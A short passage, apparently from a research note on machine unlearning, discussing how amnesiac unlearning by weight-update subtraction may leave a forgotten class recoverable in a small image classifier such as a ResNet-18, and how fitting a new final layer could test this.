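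The effect of subtraction is harder to predict when batches are sorted by class. Subtraction would leave the training on other classes in the weights, but the overshoot could damage the features for every class.

Partial amnesiac unlearning seems most likely to leave the class recoverable, because it subtracts little more than is needed to hide the class. A new final layer fitted to the unlearned network might therefore recognise the class almost as well as the original network did. Checking this would require fitting such a layer to the unlearned network and to several networks retrained with different random seeds, which is practical for models as small as a ResNet-18.
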